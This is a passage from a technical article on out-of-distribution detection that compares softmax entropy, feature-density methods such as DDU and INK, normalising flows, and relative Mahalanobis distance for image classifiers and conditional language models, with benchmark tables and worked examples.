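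To test this, they added ambiguous digits to MNIST and used images of clothing as OOD inputs. In a ResNet-18 with the limit on stretching, entropy had an AUROC of 83.0% and feature density had one of 99.9%. But in LeNet, a small convolutional network without residual connections, entropy reached 84.2% and feature density only 71.4%. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped only when the features kept unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones.

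The distinction also matters when choosing which images to label. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five most uncertain images from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one. The classifier reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels with feature density, but peaked at about 50% with softmax entropy, which keeps selecting ambiguous digits.

### Why one mixture cannot do both jobs

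The Gaussians in DDU also define a class posterior, but Mukhoti and colleagues argue for keeping the softmax because the best parameters for the feature density and for the posterior generally differ. For example, suppose a single feature forms two equally large clusters, N(−5,1) and N(5,1), and 4% of the labels in each cluster are wrong. We fit two Gaussians with means −m and m and a shared variance v.

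| What the fit maximises | m | v | m/v | Posterior at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the features | 5 | 1 | 5 | almost exactly 1 |
| Joint likelihood with labels | 4.6 | 4.84 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| Posterior alone | – | – | about 0.32 | about 0.96 |

The correct posterior at 5 is 0.96. Fitting the density recovers the clusters' true shape but ignores the wrong labels. The joint fit stretches each Gaussian to cover its mislabelled points, which distorts the density and still leaves the classifier far too confident. Only the posterior fit is well calibrated, and it determines just the ratio m/v.

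On CIFAR-10, the Gaussians classified 95.9% of images correctly and the same network's softmax classified 96.0%, but the Gaussians had a higher expected calibration error, at 4.1% compared with 2.3%. Using one model for both purposes therefore worsened calibration more than accuracy.

### What spectral normalisation contributes

DDU uses spectral normalisation to limit stretching. This scales down a weight matrix when its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, exceeds a chosen cap. The cap should keep small input changes from causing large feature changes, while the residual connections should keep different inputs apart. The digit experiments used a cap of 3, which is too high for the guarantee for residual blocks to apply.

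The next table gives AUROCs in percent for a Wide-ResNet, averaged over 25 training runs. "SN" stands for spectral normalisation.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Softmax entropy, SN | 94.1 | 90.0 | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| Feature density | 96.1 | 90.9 | 87.5 | 78.1 |
| Feature density, SN (DDU) | 97.9 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 83.1 |
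| Entropy of five networks | 97.7 | 92.1 | 79.5 | 83.0 |

DDU performs about as well as an ensemble of five networks with roughly a fifth of the computation. It needs no OOD examples for tuning and barely changes accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the residual connections contribute more than spectral normalisation, which fits the small differences on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, however, feature density without normalisation was worse than entropy, and normalisation raised its score by 5 points. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, DDU scored 10 points higher than entropy in a network without normalisation. Entropy in the normalised network achieved 8 of those points, so most of the gain doesn't require a density.

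DDU kept its lead on harder images but was not a good detector there. With ImageNet as the familiar data and ImageNet-O as the OOD data, it reached 59.4% on a ResNet-50, compared with 50.7% for softmax entropy. ImageNet-O also disadvantages softmax scores, because its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence.

### A density on a sphere

Burapacheep and Li avoid covariance matrices by scaling every feature vector to length 1, so that all features lie on a sphere. Each class has a mean direction μ_c, also of length 1, and its density falls off with the angle from that direction:

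p(h|c) = A exp(μ_c·h/τ).

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays the role of a Gaussian on a sphere. The temperature τ sets the spread, and a smaller τ makes the distribution tighter. The constant A depends only on τ and the number of features, so it is the same for every class. With C equally common classes, averaging the class densities gives

p(h) = (A/C) Σ_c exp(μ_c·h/τ).

Their intrinsic-likelihood score (INK) is τ times the logarithm of that sum. Taking logarithms proves their theorem that the score equals τ log p(h) plus a constant, so it ranks inputs exactly as the density does. Like the energy score, INK is a log-sum-exp of logits, but the fixed lengths and the absence of biases prevent all the logits from being shifted together.

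Suppose there are two features, cats point in the direction 0° and dogs in the direction 90°, and τ is 0.1.

| Direction of the features | INK score | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.99995 |
| 45° | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.99995 |
| 225° | −0.64 | 0.50 |

An input at 180° points directly away from the cats and at right angles to the dogs. The classifier labels it a dog with high confidence, so MSP accepts it, but INK gives it a low score.

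The theorem assumes that the features follow this mixture, but training does not ensure this, because it still maximises only the probability of the label given the features. Suppose 90% of the training photographs show a cat and a dog together, are labelled "cat" or "dog" at random, and have features at 45°. The posterior of 0.50 there is correct, so changing it would not reduce the loss. The true feature density is highest at 45°, yet INK scores those photographs below any ordinary photograph of a cat. So the misalignment argument against the energy score also applies to features.

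The temperature is another source of mismatch. On CIFAR, Burapacheep and Li trained with τ = 0.1 but scored with τ = 0.05, a value they chose using images with added noise. The score is therefore the log density of a tighter mixture than the one in the training loss.

### Rankings that reverse with the network

Burapacheep and Li tested INK on a ResNet-50 and on ViT-B-16, a pretrained vision transformer, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The far-OOD columns average three datasets. The near-OOD dataset is NINCO, which avoids images of known classes. ASH simplifies a network's activations before computing the energy score. All values are AUROCs in percent.

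| Score | ResNet-50, far | ResNet-50, near | ViT, far | ViT, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.3 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 78.1 |
| Energy score | 89.9 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 66.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 61.6 | 62.4 | 92.6 | 86.5 |
| ASH | 94.5 | 83.4 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
| INK | 96.8 | 86.4 | 89.1 | 84.6 |

On the ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score is 24 points worse than MSP on far-OOD images, but on the transformer it is the best of the five scores on both kinds of image. A user who chose a score based on one network's results could easily pick the worst score for the other network. This problem is not limited to densities, since ASH falls from 94.5% on the ResNet-50 to near chance on the transformer. INK stays well above MSP on both networks, which is better evidence for it than its first place on the ResNet-50.

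How well a Mahalanobis score works seems to depend on how the network was trained as well as on its architecture. SSD+, another method in the comparison, also uses a Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-50, but it trains the network to place images of the same class close together. It reached 85.0% on far-OOD images, compared with 61.6% for the other Mahalanobis implementation. The two implementations may differ in other ways, including the layers they use, so training may not explain the whole gap.

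The same caution applies to INK's lead. Its ResNet-50 started from a network with that kind of training, whereas the networks for MSP, energy and ASH used ordinary cross-entropy. CIDER is a closer comparison because it trains with a similar spherical loss but scores an image by its distance to nearby training features. On far-OOD images, INK beat CIDER by 4.8 points with the ResNet-50 but lost by 0.6 with the transformer, so the density formula helped only with the ResNet-50.

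INK has little effect on classification accuracy. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 classified 76.6% of images correctly with the spherical loss and 76.2% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, the spherical loss lowered a ResNet-34's accuracy by 0.8 points. INK's detection gains were smaller on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 79.3%, compared with 79.4% for the energy score.

### More flexible densities on features

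If the features don't follow Gaussian distributions, a normalising flow can model their distribution instead. In open-set recognition, where test images may belong to classes absent from training, a threshold on the flow's density would reject images from unknown classes, and the softmax would choose among the known ones. Mukhoti and colleagues mentioned flows as a possible improvement but did not test them because simple Gaussians were already competitive.

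Training the flow and the classifier together can raise the density of the features without limit while doing nothing to help the model recognise familiar inputs. If the network halves all 512 of its features and doubles the weights of its final layer, the logits and the cross-entropy loss stay the same. But the features now occupy a much smaller volume, so their log density rises by 512 log 2, or 355 nats, once the flow adapts. Each repetition raises it by the same amount. Freezing the features before fitting the flow prevents this, as does fixing the length of the feature vector. An invertible network also avoids it, because its density formula includes the change in volume.

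The same effect makes densities from different networks hard to compare. Mukhoti and colleagues report that the average log density of CIFAR-10 test features rose from −1,715 to −325 as the training set grew from 10% to 100% of the data. They interpret this as falling uncertainty, but each training set produced a different feature space, so part of the rise could be a change in the scale of the features.

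More flexibility doesn't reliably improve detection either, as both Järve and colleagues' diffusion density on ImageNet-200 and Li and colleagues' mixtures of Gaussians showed.

A density model can also use the classifier's logits alone. In *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*, Wang (2020) freezes a trained classifier and adds a small network that maps its logits to a new representation, with one Gaussian per class. Training raises the density under the correct class and lowers it under the others. The model rejects an input if its density under the predicted class is below that class's threshold. Each threshold is set to reject 1% of the correctly classified training images of its class.

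For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 95.16% to 95.01%, and the model rejected 98.4% of SVHN images. It also rejected 4.1% of ordinary test images, about four times the intended share. This suggests that the classifier's outputs fit its training images more tightly than new ones, so a threshold set on training data can reject more ordinary images than intended. Wang found that the model rejected 40.5% of photographs with blur, noise and similar damage, and that accuracy on the rest was 89.2%, compared with 73.7% without rejection. Only 26.3% of all the damaged images were misclassified, so many of the rejected ones must have been classified correctly.

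### Summaries and translations

A model that summarises or translates text is also a conditional model. It predicts each output word from the input and the words so far, so it learns p(y|x), where y is a whole text. The natural counterpart of MSP is perplexity, which is low when the model gives its own output a high average log probability per word. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found that perplexity flags unfamiliar inputs poorly. One reason may be that a model can give a high probability to a stock sentence that doesn't summarise the article. In a common failure, their summariser, fine-tuned on BBC news, responded to some CNN articles with a notice that all images are copyrighted.

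One method averages the final-layer activations over all the words of the input to get a single vector, called an embedding, and does the same for the output. It then fits one Gaussian to the embeddings of the training texts and another to those of a broad background collection, such as web pages. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the squared distance to the training Gaussian minus the squared distance to the background one. An article that is unusual for any kind of text is far from both Gaussians, so the subtraction removes part of the distance common to both. Jie Ren applied the same idea earlier to image likelihoods, using a background model.

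The table gives AUROCs for the summariser, with scores computed from its outputs.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than guessing. The logistic regression in the last row, a discriminative classifier trained to separate training embeddings from background ones, detected these articles best. This makes sense because the best test is a ratio of two densities, which such a classifier estimates directly. Ren and colleagues still prefer the relative distance in some uses because it gives other news scores between those of BBC articles and dialogues, while the logistic regression's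 scores for the two kinds of OOD text largely overlap.

For an English–French translator, the relative distance of the input embedding had an AUROC of at least 0.79 on eight of nine test sets, while that of perplexity never exceeded 0.66. On the ninth, a set of legal texts, the relative distance scored 0.389 and no method did much better than chance. The legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set, and the model translated them best. Accepting them counts as an error on the benchmark, even though it would help a user who wants good translations.

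Perplexity sometimes predicts the quality of an output better than the relative distance does. Ren and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On BBC articles, the τ with human ratings of the summaries was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for the relative distance of the output. On chat dialogues, the τ for perplexity fell to 0.068. Over all the summarisation data, τ was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the relative distance and 0.415 for the sum of their percentile ranks. For translation quality, perplexity predicted better than the relative distance even over all the data, and combining them helped again.

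This supports DDU's approach of using the conditional model for familiar inputs and the feature density to detect when not to trust that model. Ren and colleagues tested only models with a separate encoder and decoder, though they expected the method to work with decoder-only models such as GPT-3 too.
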